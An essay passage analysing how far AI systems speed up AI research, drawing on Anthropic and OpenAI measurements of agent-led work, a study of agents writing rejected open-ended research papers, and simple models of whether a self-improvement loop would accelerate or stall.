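| Construction tenfold and the search 2.2-fold | 30% | 46 years |
| Construction and the search, both tenfold | 66% | 10.4 years |

If only construction gets faster, the discovery has to come within 19.5 years instead of 15, so the chance of success within 20 years is 19.5/118.5, or 16%. The town's bridge, which needs no discovery, had an even chance of opening within 7.3 years. If its builders also worked ten times faster, that would fall to about nine months. The goal that needs a discovery would then take about 136 times as long as the bridge, compared with 14 times before. So if automation speeds up only the building, the distinction between science-limited and engineering-limited goals matters more.

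Researchers also build things in order to search. Suppose a researcher spends six months of every ten building and running experiments, and four deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the building and running ten times faster, each round takes 4.6 months, and the researcher gets through 2.2 times as many rounds. Even if that work took no time, the researcher would get through only 2.5 times as many. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example from the company's own work, where Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

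### Engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

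Anthropic ran this test on its own models and warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The human figure also covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is more informative than either number alone.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gave a broader measure. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 4 an AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above,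 where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Labour is plentiful, since about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

A person still chooses the task, so the word "leads" can give the wrong impression. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at level 5 would identify the problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. Anthropic found no work at that level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that companies have no standard method for making such ratings and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

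That month, OpenAI also claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the "intern" still failed or needed help on about two thirds of them. It did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing the code that runs finished models (25%).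 Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

By October OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. Model improvement has not sped up nearly as much. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough, and most of the extra agent work came too recently to have had much effect on the index. But OpenAI said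 in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent activity.

### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no fixed score. The questions were central to two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of new data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and rented processors. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

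The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the researchers who ran the study gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' early ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own first approaches, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the project on tables, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then treated this weak search as strong evidence and argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

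Each agent could also ask for a review from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. None of these reviews recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes. It did find real-world data to test, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

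Two questions are a small sample, the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose. A more sympathetic team might have graded the papers somewhat higher, but it would have had trouble excusing the hand-picked data or the fact that both papers exceeded the page limit.

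Anthropic reports a much better result for a project it also calls open-ended. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

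Kirgis and colleagues group this project with automatically scored tasks, and the automatic scoring probably explains much of the difference. The agents designed every experiment, but they could see whether each one had raised the score, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

AI systems therefore look well suited to goals that people reach by trial and measurement, as long as the trials run on a computer. They can test many versions of a training program in a week. If they had been designing injectors for the F-1 rocket engine, they would still have had to wait for someone to build and fire the engines.

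### Who supplies the ideas

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement one decision at a time. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

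These percentages overstate how often the models would improve on a researcher's decisions, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If researchers could have done better on one decision in five, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time overall. Researchers would benefit from asking for its suggestions but would usually be wrong to choose them over their own.

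OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Those working on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from text) credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

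These accounts are hard to weigh, since people may overrate their own contributions and OpenAI sells Codex, but they fit the company's earlier data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agent use grew at every stage of research between January and August, but researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning. If the accounts are right, AI systems have begun to contribute to ideas in at least one part of the work.

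AI models' recent successes with open problems in mathematics are stronger evidence that AI can speed up discovery itself, since a proof needs little besides the idea. To estimate a hazard rate from these successes, someone would need to count the conjectures from a fixed list that mathematicians and their AI systems settle each year. If a conjecture's yearly chance of being settled rose from 1 in 170 to 1 in 17, its chance of being settled within 20 years would rise from 11% to 70%.

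But mathematicians know what they are trying to prove, whereas people looking for a principle still missing for AGI can't yet describe it and might need years to confirm that they had found it. Rapid progress on conjectures is a good reason to raise the estimated rate of discovery in AI, but by a much smaller factor than the speedup in mathematics.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI systems speed up AI research, the better systems that result may speed it up further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on whether research speed grows faster than the work each new improvement requires. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and each later one needs 50% more work than the one before. If every improvement doubles the speed of research, the next ones take 9 months, then less than 7, and even an endless series would take only four years in total. If each makes research only 20% faster,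 the next ones take 15 months, then almost 19, and the loop slows down.

Real research could not keep to the faster schedule for long. If people need three months to choose a direction for each improvement, no improvement can take less than three months. OpenAI has also named computing power as a possible limit, one that could matter more as other limits disappear.

Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for compounding gains, with people still setting directions and judging results. It considers a stall unlikely but possible, because good research judgement might not come from more computing power and data, and might need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. In that case, AI systems would lack the judgement needed to find that idea, and people would have to find it themselves, though with much faster help.

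Anthropic's main reply is that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This describes well how researchers spend their time, but it doesn't show that most of the progress comes from that work. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains they studied to the transformer alone. If that is typical, the largest gains could still have to wait for a few rare ideas even if AI systems took over nearly all the work.

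In a report from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "broad" and "narrow" AI capabilities and consider what would happen if only the narrow ones sped up. According to Kirgis and colleagues, they call for more data on how AI systems compare with human researchers across the whole range of research work. Kirgis and colleagues supply a little of that data with their own tests, which they call shadow evaluations, but concede that AI progress may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested.

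### One skill or two

Anthropic describes everyday research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. If discovering a principle is a longer chain of the same kind, AI systems could learn to do it by becoming more reliable at each step. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time will get through 100 choices without an error 37% of the time, and at 99.9% that rises to 90%. On this view, a modest improvement in ordinary decisions might look like a sudden new talent. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" could be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

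The rejected papers are evidence for the opposite view, that discovery takes a separate skill. The agents had time and money left, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. Human researchers also make many wrong choices, but they can recognise a dead end and start again, whereas the agents only made small corrections. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others poor reasoning or a habit of clinging to early conclusions.

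Developers might still be able to train a separate skill. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could reward models for work the reviewers approved, much as they trained reasoning models on problems with known answers. The reviewing copies rejected the agents' drafts, which is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

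Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5. If grades rise as agents learn to handle longer engineering tasks, that will be evidence that research and engineering depend on a single skill. Grades that stay low while engineering improves will suggest two separate skills. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 2017 and see whether it could invent something like the transformer. Failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on less text might be too weak overall.
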